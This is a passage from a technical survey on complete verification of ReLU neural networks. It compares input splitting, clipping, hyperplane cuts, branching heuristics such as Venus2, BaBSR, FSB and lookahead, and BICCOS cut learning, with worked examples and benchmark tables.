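Venus ran with its dependency analyser switched off, so implications did not contribute to this result. NSVerify also uses an integer program but doesn't split the input, so splitting is the most likely reason for the gap. But Venus has other advantages over NSVerify, such as tighter bounds, and Botoeva and colleagues did not run Venus without splitting on these networks.

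The count of six probably exaggerates the gap, because NSVerify reached the 24-hour limit for the whole benchmark. Each failed query took an hour, so it could attempt only about 30. Venus and Neurify were much closer. Neurify was about twice as fast on the queries both solved, and Venus had the lower total time only because it solved three more.

A more recent case also favours splitting over a single integer program. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) checks whether a network's output always moves in the required direction when one input increases. The networks have two hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons, and almost every neuron is unstable over the full input box. In preliminary runs, the integer program failed to finish within 90 seconds per rule, even with 80 binary variables. The experiments therefore used input splitting with interval bounds, along with a search for counterexamples.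 On a box where every neuron is stable, the bound on the network's slope is exact. If time runs out, splitting still gives a partial result, the fraction of the input volume that the verifier has proved. But the integer program had to encode the network's derivatives as well as its outputs, which made it harder than an ordinary verification query of that size.

### Why many inputs defeat splitting

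Suppose a first-layer neuron gives equal weight to n inputs with equal ranges. Halving one input's range narrows the neuron's interval by a fraction 1/(2n), which is 10% for five inputs but only 0.06% for 784. To narrow the interval by 10% throughout the input set, a verifier needs only two boxes for five inputs, but for 784 it has to halve the ranges of 157 inputs, which gives 2¹⁵⁷ boxes.

Real networks weight their inputs unequally, and a good heuristic would split the important ones first. Even so, splitting the input domain slowed Venus down on typical queries about handwritten digits. Splitting ReLU phases generally works better with this many inputs, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also notes.

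The two kinds of split are compatible. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a subproblem as a part of the input set together with a list of fixed phases. Recent methods also use each kind of information to improve the other.

### Clipping away what is already proved

An ordinary split keeps the whole of both halves, even if the current bounds already prove the property on most of them. Clip-and-Verify, the 2025 method of Zhou and colleagues, removes the proved part. It relies on the fact that bound propagation gives a linear function of the inputs before it gives a number. In the running example, that function is y ≤ 0.9 + 0.45x₂. Its maximum of 1.35 is too high, but it already proves the claim wherever x₂ is at most 0.222. Only the inputs above that value still need checking, and recomputing the bounds for them gives a tighter function:

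| Pass | Range of x₂ | Upper bound on the output | Claim proved for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 1.350 | x₂ ≤ 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.222 to 1 | 1.152 | x₂ ≤ 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.765 to 1 | 0.994 | all remaining inputs |

Three passes prove the claim without any splits, implications or integer variables. On harder problems, the verifier still has to split the input domain, and it clips each half using the linear bound computed for the parent domain.

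The output bound usually involves several inputs, so the unproved region is a box with a slanted piece cut off. Clip-and-Verify handles this region in two ways. The first, relaxed clipping, replaces it with the smallest box that contains it. To find each input's new limit, the method sets the other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for that input. It then evaluates the stored linear bounds of all neurons over the smaller box. In one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for repeating the full bound propagation.

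Complete clipping keeps the slanted edge by finding, for each selected neuron, the exact maximum or minimum of the neuron's linear bound over the part of the box that satisfies the constraint. It adds a multiple β of the constraint to the bound, much as GCP-CROWN does with cuts. The result is piecewise linear in β, so the method can find the best value by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time, which always gives a valid bound but not always the tightest one. On one ACAS Xu query, this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy, even when limited to ten iterations.

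Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and tested it on three benchmarks that the verifier solves by input splitting. The relaxed version in this table clips after each split, and the complete version uses both methods:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: subproblems | 7.15 million | 2.56 million | 1.53 million |
| ACAS Xu: time | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
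| LSNC (neural controllers): subproblems | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million |
| LSNC: time | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| NN4Sys (computer systems): subproblems | 4.44 million | 2.30 million | 2.14 million |
| NN4Sys: time | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Clipping reduced the number of subproblems much more than the running time, and on NN4Sys complete clipping took longer than no clipping. On ACAS Xu, clipping raised the number of verified properties from 138 to 139, and two hard queries account for nearly all the time saved. The time for one fell from 19.2 seconds to less than 4. The other exceeded its 120-second limit without clipping but took less than 10 seconds with it. The remaining queries averaged about one second either way.

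Clipping made a larger difference on three control problems. The task in each is to prove that a neural controller is stable over a wide range of physical states, which can be hard even with few inputs because the input box is large. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN solved none of them within three days. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22 hours. On a version with a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems.

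### Using phases to shrink the box

The constraints for clipping come from the network's output bounds in input splitting, and from the neurons' phases if the verifier splits on those instead. Fixing a neuron as active requires z ≥ 0, so its linear upper bound must also be at least 0, which is a linear condition on the inputs. Fixing a neuron as inactive similarly requires its linear lower bound to be at most 0.

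Zhou and colleagues give an example with x₁ between −1 and 2, x₂ between −2 and 1, and two pre-activations:

- z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6
- z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7

The property to verify is that y₁ − y₂ is never negative. Over the full box, z₂ can reach 5, so neuron 2 is unstable. If the verifier fixes neuron 1 as inactive, then x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Relaxed clipping turns this constraint into x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7, which lowers the maximum of z₂ to about −2.7. Complete clipping gives the exact maximum, −3. Either result proves that neuron 2 is inactive whenever neuron 1 is. Both outputs are then 0, so the property holds in this branch.

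Clipping can therefore apply the effect of an implication without testing pairs of neurons or storing a list of implications. It also uses all the phases fixed in a branch, so it can find consequences that don't follow from any single phase. Unlike a dependency cut, it has no effect until the verifier has fixed a phase.

The next table gives the number of image-classifier queries verified with phase splitting. It adds clipping first to β-CROWN and then to BICCOS:

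| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping | BICCOS | With clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping helped on every benchmark, including those where the verifier already used cuts. On CIFAR-100, adding clipping to β-CROWN reduced the average number of subproblems per verified query from 1,536 to 153. Kaulen and colleagues report that Clip-and-Verify was new in the version of α,β-CROWN that won the 2025 competition.

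Applying complete clipping to every neuron can take more time than it saves. On one CIFAR-10 network, clipping the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each layer verified 86 queries in 4.2 seconds on average. Clipping all of them more than halved the number of subproblems again, but the average time rose to 8.2 seconds and one query timed out.

Relaxed clipping also becomes less effective with many inputs. In the running example, fixing the first neuron as active requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.1, which forces both inputs to be at least 0.1. If the neuron summed four such inputs instead, any three could contribute up to 3, so requiring a sum of at least 1.1 would not restrict the fourth. Complete clipping could still use this condition because it does not reduce the condition to a separate limit on each input.

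*Fit-LRP* (2026) identifies two further limitations of Clip-and-Verify. The method processes multiple constraints one at a time, which can leave the bounds looser than necessary, and it cannot clip to a non-convex region. *Fit-LRP* extends the method by computing the exact maximum of the final linear bound under several constraints at once.

### Splitting along a hyperplane

Halving an input's range always cuts the input box parallel to one of its sides, but the boundary between a neuron's phases is usually slanted. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) shows how this can prevent a proof. Its example network computes the larger of two inputs x and y, both between 0 and 1, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.

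The second neuron changes phase along the diagonal x = y, so it stays unstable on any box whose interior the diagonal crosses, however small the box is. On a square with sides of length h at the corner (1, 1), the triangle bound is 1 + h/2. This approaches 1 as h shrinks but never reaches it, so halving the input ranges never completes the proof. This is an extreme case, because the true maximum is exactly 1 and the property has no margin. Six halvings of each input are enough at that corner to prove that the output is at most 1.01.

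Splitting the input domain once, along y = x, is enough to verify the original property. The output is y where the second neuron is active and x where it is inactive, and neither can exceed 1.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes such cuts in four steps:

1. Compute linear lower and upper bounds on every neuron in terms of the inputs.
2. Choose an unstable neuron.
3. Divide the inputs into a region where the neuron's lower bound is at least 0, a region where its upper bound is at most 0, and a region between them.
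4. Rotate the coordinates of each region so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, find a box around the region in the new coordinates, and repeat.

The neuron is active in the first region and inactive in the second, but it can remain unstable in the third. For a first-layer neuron, both linear bounds equal z, so the third region is just the boundary and the cut is the same as a phase split. In later layers, the gap between the bounds can make the third region large. DCut uses neuron phases to determine where to split, whereas Clip-and-Verify uses them only to shrink the boxes that remain after a split. DCut also keeps each neuron's best earlier bounds, so a neuron that becomes stable stays stable in all later subproblems.

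Hjort and Rezine compared DCut on ACAS Xu with ReluVal, a 2018 tool that halves one input at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems on 93.5% of the queries. On one query it verified 64 subproblems and ReluVal verified 33,000. On another, DCut verified 17,532 and ReluVal 621,592. But DCut was faster on only 11.6% of the queries, because it has to solve linear programs for every split to find the new boxes. These programs are small, since they involve only the inputs and the cuts made so far.

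DCut isn't guaranteed to terminate, so it is not yet a complete verifier. Hjort and Rezine suggest combining it with α,β-CROWN, whose tighter linear bounds could shrink the region where the chosen neuron remains unstable. They also think their rule for choosing that neuron may be one reason some subproblems needed more splits than ReluVal's.

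## Choosing the neuron to branch on

A verifier that splits on phases picks one unstable neuron at a time, and a poor choice near the top of the search can mean repeating the same work in every branch below it. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, the ideal rule minimises the total time spent computing bounds, and the number of subproblems is often a good approximation of that time. That number isn't available before the search, so the verifier ranks the neurons with a score. Some scores use implications to count the other neurons a split would fix. Others estimate how much the split would tighten the bound on the output.

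### Following the implication graph

Venus adds dependency cuts but lets Gurobi decide where to branch. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, gave its successor, Venus2, a branching procedure of its own:

1. Build the implication graph.
2. For each neuron, follow the arrows from its active phase and from its inactive phase, and count the phases reached. The sum of the two counts is the neuron's dependency degree.
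3. Split on the neuron with the highest degree.
4. In each of the two cases, fix the chosen neuron and every neuron whose phase follows from it.
5. Discard a case if the arrows lead to both phases of the same neuron, because no input can produce it.
6. Repeat until the cases reach a set depth, then give each one to Gurobi as a separate integer program.

The property holds if it holds in every remaining case. Venus2 can solve the integer programs for these cases in parallel, and each has fewer phase variables than the original because a fixed neuron doesn't need one. A dependency cut, by contrast, keeps the variables of both dependent neurons in the program and relies on the solver to use the link between them.

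If a split makes a neuron inactive, the integer program needs the condition z ≤ 0 as well as y = 0. Otherwise it would allow inputs for which z is positive and the true output is not 0. A neuron that becomes inactive through an implication doesn't need the extra condition, since every input in the case already meets it. Venus2 leaves it out, though including it could tighten the relaxation.

### A graph with four neurons

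Suppose a network has four unstable neurons, a, b, c and d, and three implications:

- a active → b inactive
- b inactive → c inactive
- d active → c active

In terms of the phase variables, these dependencies mean that δ_d ≤ δ_c ≤ δ_b ≤ 1 − δ_a. Only five sequences of four 0/1 values never decrease, so 5 of the 16 phase combinations remain.

The contrapositives add three more arrows: b active → a inactive, c active → b active, and c inactive → d inactive. Following all six arrows gives these counts:

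| Neuron | Fixed if it is active | Fixed if it is inactive | Dependency degree | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d | none | 3 | 0 |
| b | a | c, d | 3 | 0.5 |
| c | a, b | d | 3 | 0.5 |
| d | a, b, c | none | 3 | 0 |

Every neuron has the same dependency degree, so Venus2's rule results in a tie. Without the contrapositives, neuron a would have a degree of 2, b and d would have 1, and c would have 0. Neuron a would then rank first only because of the direction in which the implications were written.

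The last column gives a score that Davis and colleagues use in their lookahead method. If a split fixes p other neurons in one case and q in the other, the score is

pq/(p + q + 1).

Dependency degree is higher when a split removes more phase variables in total across its two cases. The balance score is also higher when a split removes many variables, but only if it removes them from both cases. Splitting on neuron a leaves no phase variables in one case and three in the other, which gives the solver 1 + 8 = 9 combinations. Splitting on neuron b leaves one and two, which gives 2 + 4 = 6.

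The number of remaining combinations supports giving a balance score of 0 to a neuron that fixes three others in one case and none in the other. With n unstable neurons, a split that fixes p others in one case and q in the other leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵖ + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᑫ combinations. If q is 0, the second term alone is 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the total is more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ however large p is. A split that fixes just one other neuron in each case leaves exactly 2ⁿ⁻¹.

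This comparison assumes that the verifier ignores the implications after the first split. If it keeps applying them and has to fix every phase, any order of splitting produces the same five cases after four splits. A balanced split can still help because it tightens the bounds in both cases early, and the verifier can often use the bounds to settle a case before fixing every phase.

The graph can also show that a case is impossible. Suppose a fourth implication requires d to be active whenever a is. The arrows from "a active" then lead to both "d inactive" and "d active", so a can never be active. Venus2 discards that case and continues with a inactive, so the split creates no extra subproblem.

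Neither score accounts for which neurons a split fixes, so a split that fixes ten neurons with almost no influence on the output ranks above one that fixes two that determine whether the proof succeeds.

### Reusing the graph and delaying the first split

Building the graph takes most of the time needed to choose a neuron. For L layers of S neurons, building it takes O(L·S⁴) steps, while counting the reachable phases takes O(L²·S³), according to Kouvaros and Lomuscio. With six layers of 256 neurons, building the graph takes about 43 times as many steps as counting the phases, if the constants are similar.

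Venus2 uses one graph to choose several splits, and the graph's implications stay valid after each one. But each split tightens some bounds and can create implications that the graph doesn't contain, so Venus2 may not choose the neuron with the highest current degree. When no remaining neuron has arrows to other neurons, Venus2 recomputes the bounds and builds a new graph.

Venus2 also delays its own branching until a problem proves hard. Gurobi first works on the whole problem while Venus2 counts the nodes in Gurobi's search tree. If the count passes a threshold, Venus2 goes back to the original problem and starts branching. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and a six-layer digit classifier, the threshold was 500 nodes and the branching depth was 7. For a four-layer and a two-layer classifier, the thresholds were 5,000 and 10,000 nodes, and the branching depth was 4.

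Intermediate values worked best for both settings. With a low threshold, Venus2 builds graphs for problems that Gurobi would soon have solved, and with a high one it delays branching on problems that need it. With a small depth, it makes little use of the graph, while a large depth leads it to split on neurons with few dependents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio studied these effects on two of the benchmarks they also used to compare Venus2 with other tools, so the comparison may favour Venus2 somewhat.

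### What Venus2 achieved

The comparison used 186 queries on the ACAS Xu networks and 150 on the digit classifiers, with a limit of 30 minutes per query. Each entry gives the number of queries solved and the average time:

| Benchmark | Queries | Venus2 | nnenum | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186, 11.3 s | 186, 1.8 s | 184, 123.3 s |
| Two layers, radius 0.02 | 25 | 25, 0.3 s | 25, 1.7 s | 25, 0.6 s |
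| Two layers, radius 0.05 | 25 | 25, 2.8 s | 25, 19.1 s | 25, 5.5 s |
| Four layers, radius 0.02 | 25 | 25, 4.3 s | 24, 96.5 s | 24, 83.6 s |
| Four layers, radius 0.05 | 25 | 25, 383.1 s | 6, 1,267.8 s | 3, 1,603.1 s |
| Six layers, radius 0.02 | 25 | 25, 120.9 s | 21, 293.0 s | 9, 1,112.2 s |
| Six layers, radius 0.05 | 25 | 25, 605.7 s | 6, 1,270.9 s | 3, 1,595.0 s |

Venus2 solved all 336 queries, taking 96.6 seconds on average. The next best tool, nnenum, which tracks sets of reachable values through the network, solved 293 with an average of 237.0 seconds. The averages calculated from the table's rows are slightly lower, about 89 and 220 seconds, but their ratio is nearly the same.

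The difference comes from the hard queries. Of the 43 queries that nnenum failed to solve, 38 were on the four- and six-layer networks at radius 0.05. On ACAS Xu, nnenum solved every query, six times as fast as Venus2, and it was one of the two tools that outperformed Venus2 on easy digit queries.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio then changed one feature of Venus2 at a time, using the queries at radius 0.05:

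| Version | Two layers | Four layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Venus2 | 25, 2.8 s | 25, 383.1 s | 25, 605.7 s |
| New graph for every split | 25, 6.6 s | 24, 471.5 s | 17, 1,096.9 s |
| Random choice of neuron | 25, 4.3 s | 23, 712.1 s | 18, 1,105.4 s |
| One thread | 25, 6.0 s | 24, 501.3 s | 21, 1,154.4 s |

On the six-layer network, Venus2 solved eight fewer queries when it built a new graph for every split, about the same drop as when it chose neurons at random. So a better choice of neuron helped only when Venus2 could make it quickly enough. Venus2 solved 21 of these queries on one thread, while Venus solved three on several threads, so parallel solving doesn't explain the improvement over Venus.

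Random choice is a weak baseline, though. The ablation shows that dependency degree carries useful information, but not whether the same verifier would do better with a score based on bounds.

### Estimating the new bound

The most direct way to choose a neuron is to try splitting on each candidate, compute a lower bound for both resulting cases, and pick the candidate that gives the best bounds. In integer programming, this is called full strong branching. With 300 unstable neurons, a single decision takes 600 bound computations.

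BaBSR, the branching rule that Bunel and colleagues introduced, replaces these computations with an estimate that scores every neuron in a single backward pass through the network. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) explains that the score approximates how the bound would change at the split neuron's own layer, without carrying the effect back to earlier layers.

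The running example shows what this leaves out. The triangle for the first neuron contributes 0.225(x₁ + x₂) + 0.45 to the upper bound on the output, which is 1.35 in total. BaBSR considers only the change in the constant:

- If the neuron is inactive, its contribution is 0, so the constant falls by 0.45. The actual bound also falls by 0.45, to 0.9.
- If the neuron is active, its contribution is x₁ + x₂ − 1.1, so the constant falls by 1.55. But the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ rise from 0.225 to 1, and the actual bound stays at 1.35.

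In the active case, the bound improves only if the verifier also fixes the second neuron as inactive, which lowers the bound to 0.9. BaBSR computes its estimate for each neuron separately, so the estimate doesn't include this effect.

If the highest score is below a threshold, BaBSR uses a backup score, which is the neuron's weight in the bound times −lu/(u − l), the height of its triangle at z = 0. In the running example, both neurons have a backup score of about 0.70.

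Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), which the same 2021 paper introduced, checks the most promising estimates by computing actual bounds. It takes up to two candidates from each layer, the top neuron under each kind of score, and computes a lower bound for both cases of each candidate. It then splits on the candidate for which the smaller of its two bounds is highest. A six-layer network has at most 12 candidates, so one decision takes at most 24 bound computations.

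FSB also changes BaBSR's first score to favour splits that improve both cases, whereas BaBSR's version can reward a large improvement in just one. The signs need checking in an implementation, because for the first neuron of the running example the printed formulas do the reverse of what the text describes. BaBSR's formula gives 0.45, the smaller change, and FSB's gives 1.55, the larger.

Taking the weaker case serves the same purpose as multiplying p and q in the balance score. But FSB measures progress by the output bound, which the verifier has to raise above zero, while the balance score measures it by the number of fixed neurons.

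BaBSR and FSB were designed for ReLUs, which change phase at z = 0. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends the approach to other functions. To reduce computation, its score estimates the bound after a split using shortcuts that carry linear bounds directly to the input rather than through every layer in between.

### Partial dependencies

The dependency degree counts only the later neurons that a split fixes. But a split can also bring a neuron close to being stable, which shrinks its triangle relaxation. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) includes these partial improvements when it scores neurons.

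The verifier replaces each unstable ReLU with a linear function plus an error term and tracks how much each error contributes to the bounds on later neurons. Splitting a neuron into its active and inactive cases removes its error in both. This tightens the output bound directly, and also indirectly, because tighter bounds on later neurons reduce their errors.

To estimate the indirect effect, Henriksen and Lomuscio compute a fraction α for every later neuron j. If the split neuron's error adds ε to the upper bound u of neuron j, then α = ε/u. A fraction of 1 means that removing the error would bring the upper bound down to 0 and make neuron j inactive. Errors that lower the lower bound work in the same way. The full score of neuron i is

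s(i) = direct effect of i + Σ αᵢⱼ s(j),

where the sum runs over the neurons in all later hidden layers. The verifier starts from the last hidden layer, where there is no indirect effect, and works backward.

Suppose neuron i has a direct effect of 0.2 and contributes to the upper bounds of two later neurons. It contributes 0.5 to the first neuron's upper bound of 1 and 0.2 to the second neuron's upper bound of 2. If the later neurons have scores of 0.6 and 1, the full score of neuron i is 0.2 + (0.5 / 1) × 0.6 + (0.2 / 2) × 1 = 0.6, three times its direct effect. If these partial effects don't fix either later neuron, they add nothing to the dependency degree.

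A similar fraction measures how much halving an input's range would narrow the bounds on each neuron. DeepSplit can therefore compare input splits and phase splits on one scale, although it allows input splits only up to a set depth so that the search terminates.

On 75 queries for the two-layer digit classifier, including the indirect effect cut DeepSplit's average time from 429.9 to 31.6 seconds and its average number of branches from 174,040 to 8,643. DeepSplit solved all 75 queries either way.

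Neither the DeepSplit paper nor the Venus2 paper compares the two tools, but both sets of experiments used the two-, four- and six-layer digit classifiers with a 30-minute limit. DeepSplit solved 177 of 225 queries at radii of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, while Venus2 solved all 150 of its queries at 0.02 and 0.05. This suggests that Venus2 was stronger on the hardest queries, but the tools ran on different machines and differ in much more than their branching scores.

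### Looking two splits ahead

The implication graph that Davis and Wu build by probing serves to prune the search and shorten cuts, not to choose splits. But Davis and colleagues, in the 2026 work that introduced lookahead branching, choose splits by a similar kind of trial. Their method has four steps:

1. Select a small set of candidate neurons with a quick score.
2. Split on each candidate, recompute the bounds in both cases, choose a second neuron with an existing heuristic and split on that too.
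3. Score the four resulting cases and combine the scores into one for the candidate.
4. Split on the candidate with the highest combined score.

With ten candidates, this takes about 60 rounds of bound propagation per decision. The method therefore looks ahead only in the first five levels of the search, where a choice affects the most subproblems, and then switches back to the existing heuristic. FSB is the special case that selects candidates with BaBSR and looks only one split ahead at every decision.

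In Marabou, Davis and colleagues select the ten neurons whose phase is most undecided, meaning that l and u are about equally far from zero. (The printed score, the larger of u/l and l/u, would instead select the most lopsided neurons. The smaller ratio fits the description.) The method then simulates each case and counts how many neurons it fixes. Probing would record these same facts as implications, so the resulting score uses much the same information as dependency degree, but it ranks neurons by the balance between the cases instead of by the total.

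With two levels of splits, the method applies the balance formula at each one. Suppose the second split fixes four neurons in each case if the candidate is active, but only one in each case if it is inactive. The second-level scores are 1.78 and 0.33, which combine to 0.19. Another candidate that fixes two neurons in each of the four cases scores higher, at 0.25, even though it fixes eight neurons in total rather than ten.

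In α,β-CROWN, the method selects the 15 candidates with the highest BaBSR scores and measures progress by bounds instead. Each split has an immediate score S₀, which can combine the width of a neuron's bounds, their distance from zero and the neuron's estimated influence on the output. The method adds half of the balance formula applied to the scores of the two cases, S⁺ and S⁻:

S₀ + 0.5 × S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1).

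The Marabou experiments added lookahead to two heuristics, BaBSR and pseudo-impact. Pseudo-impact is specific to Marabou and estimates how strongly a neuron affects the total violation of the ReLU constraints. Each query had a 30-minute limit:

| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | With lookahead | Pseudo-impact | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
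| MNIST, 20 layers × 20 neurons | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 × 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6 × 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

Over all six benchmarks, lookahead raised the number of solved queries from 1,192 to 1,228 (3%) with BaBSR and from 1,174 to 1,201 (2%) with pseudo-impact. The paper's headline figure of up to 57% comes from BaBSR on NAP.

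That figure also depends heavily on how many levels of the search Marabou looks ahead. On NAP, it solved 47 queries with five levels and 45 with ten, but only 36 with one, four, six or eight. Doubling the number of candidates to 20 reduced the count from 47 to 39. These irregular results suggest that some of the gain was luck, although with every setting Marabou solved more than the 30 queries that BaBSR solved on its own.

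Lookahead saves time mainly on hard queries. On one easy NAP query, it increased the time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. On a hard NN4Sys query, it took 7 seconds but reduced the total time from 538 to 66 seconds.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead replaced FSB for the first five rounds. This table covers the queries that the verifier proved by branching, leaving out those that it settled with an attack or with the first bounds:

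| Network | Solved with FSB | Solved with lookahead | Mean time with FSB | Mean time with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90 | 90 | 23.3 s | 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 19 | 20 | 69.5 s | 64.3 s |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 32 | 32 | 19.1 s | 15.1 s |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 47 | 47 | 19.8 s | 16.5 s |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 107 | 107 | 14.8 s | 11.5 s |
| TinyImageNet | 116 | 117 | 26.1 s | 22.7 s |

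Lookahead solved two more queries and reduced the mean times by 8% to 22%. The speed-ups listed in the paper don't match these times for five of the six networks. Much of the saving came from the first decision. Looking ahead only for that decision gave mean times of 16.2 seconds on CNN-A-Mix and 11.9 seconds on the MNIST network.

The experiments don't compare fixed-neuron counts with estimated bounds as scores in the same verifier. The Marabou results come closest, since they compare BaBSR with a method that uses counts for its first five levels. But that method also looks two splits ahead, so the improvement may come more from the extra computation than from the kind of score.

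### Branching where the proof failed

Other recent rules choose a neuron without using implications or counts of fixed neurons. DRG-BaB, introduced in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), starts from the input at which the relaxation fails. The bound on the output is linear in the inputs, so the verifier can find this worst-case input by setting each coordinate to one of its limits. If the real network meets the specification there, the failure comes from the relaxation, and DRG-BaB splits on the neuron whose relaxation contributes most to the error at that input.

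In the running example, the worst input under this rule is x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1. At this input, the second neuron has a pre-activation of 0.9, where its triangle is exact. The first neuron has a pre-activation of −1.1, where its triangle allows an output of 0.45 instead of 0. The first neuron therefore accounts for the entire gap between the bound of 1.35 and the true maximum of 0.9, so DRG-BaB would split on it, whereas BaBSR gives the two neurons equal scores.

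A neuron's score is the size of its coefficient in the bound multiplied by the gap between the triangle's upper side and the true ReLU output. The score leaves out errors on the lower side because α-CROWN can already reduce them by adjusting the slope. On the Base network for CIFAR-10, leaving out these errors reduced the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on queries that both versions solved.

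Li, Song and Li motivate the method with two neurons of equal weight, the first with bounds of −2 and 18 and the second with bounds of −4 and 4. At the worst input, their pre-activations are 8 and 0, and their relaxation errors are 1 and 2. A rule that prefers wide bounds would split on the first neuron, although the second contributes twice the error. BaBSR's backup score is 1.8 for the first neuron and 2 for the second, so it makes the same choice as DRG-BaB, and the example does not count against it.

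All three rules in this comparison ran in α,β-CROWN. Each entry gives the mean number of branches and the mean time:

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

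FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and the least time on three, so trying out a few splits was generally worth the extra computation. DRG-BaB had a lower mean time than BaBSR on two networks and a higher one on the other two. The median number of branches was at most 52 for every rule, so a few hard queries dominate these averages. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of queries despite its higher mean time.

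Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, also use a specific input to guide branching, but theirs comes from the real network, with exact ReLUs. A nonlinear solver searches for an input that makes the output as low as possible and records which neurons are active there. The verifier then adjusts the FSB scores according to how well each split fits this pattern. The aim is to branch early into the part of the problem that contains the worst case, even if the total number of branches doesn't fall. They report that this tightens the lower bounds faster than standard FSB.

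## Learning and shortening cuts during the search

When branch-and-bound closes a branch, it has proved that no counterexample has all of the phases fixed in that branch. A basic verifier discards this result, but a verifier can instead record it as a cut and use it in the rest of the search, provided the cut is short enough to affect other branches.

### What a closed branch proves

In the running example, the claim is that the output is at most 1. Fixing the first neuron as inactive lowers the output's upper bound to 0.9, which closes that branch. Any counterexample must have the first neuron active, so the verifier can record δ₁ = 1.

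This is a weaker kind of fact than an implication. The input (0, 0) makes the first neuron inactive, but the network's output there is 0, so it is not a counterexample. The cut removes real inputs but no counterexamples, so the answer to the query stays the same. However, a bound computed with the cut may not hold for every input.

The general cut comes from BICCOS, the method of Zhou and colleagues whose name stands for "branch-and-bound inferred cuts with constraint strengthening". Suppose a closed branch has fixed the neurons in a set A as active and those in a set I as inactive, k neurons in all. For any assignment of phases, the sum of δ over A plus the sum of 1 − δ over I counts how many of these k phases the assignment shares. A counterexample shares at most k − 1. Moving the constants to the right gives

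Σ δᵢ (i in A) − Σ δⱼ (j in I) ≤ |A| − 1.

With two neurons, this cut is a dependency cut. It is δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 if the excluded combination has both neurons active, δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 1 if it has both inactive, and δ₁ ≤ δ₂ if it has only the first active. Venus's longer cuts, for implications that hold only in one branch, have the same general form. For example, the earlier cut δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 + δ₃ excludes neurons 1 and 2 being active while neuron 3 is inactive.

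A cut on k phases removes a share of 2⁻ᵏ of the phase combinations. Its effect on the relaxation shrinks even faster, because it slices one corner off a k-dimensional cube, and that corner has a volume of 1/k!:

| Phases in the cut | Combinations removed | Relaxed region removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.00003% |

Like Venus's longer cuts, a cut that lists every phase fixed in its branch has no effect elsewhere in the same search tree, so the verifier must drop some of those phases before the cut can help.

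### How BICCOS shortens its cuts

BICCOS removes phases that were probably not needed to close a branch, then checks whether the branch still closes without them. It scores each fixed phase by how much the bound improved when the search made that split. It drops the low-scoring half, except for phases with a positive multiplier in the bound computation, and recomputes the bound with the remaining phases. If the bound still proves the property, the remaining phases give a valid, shorter cut.

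Suppose the verifier fixes the first neuron of the running example as active, which leaves the bound at 1.35, and then fixes the second as inactive, which lowers the bound to 0.9. The full cut is δ₁ ≤ δ₂. The first split has a score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.45, so BICCOS drops the first. The bound is still 0.9 with only the second neuron fixed as inactive, so the cut shortens to δ₂ = 1, which applies whether the first neuron is active or inactive.

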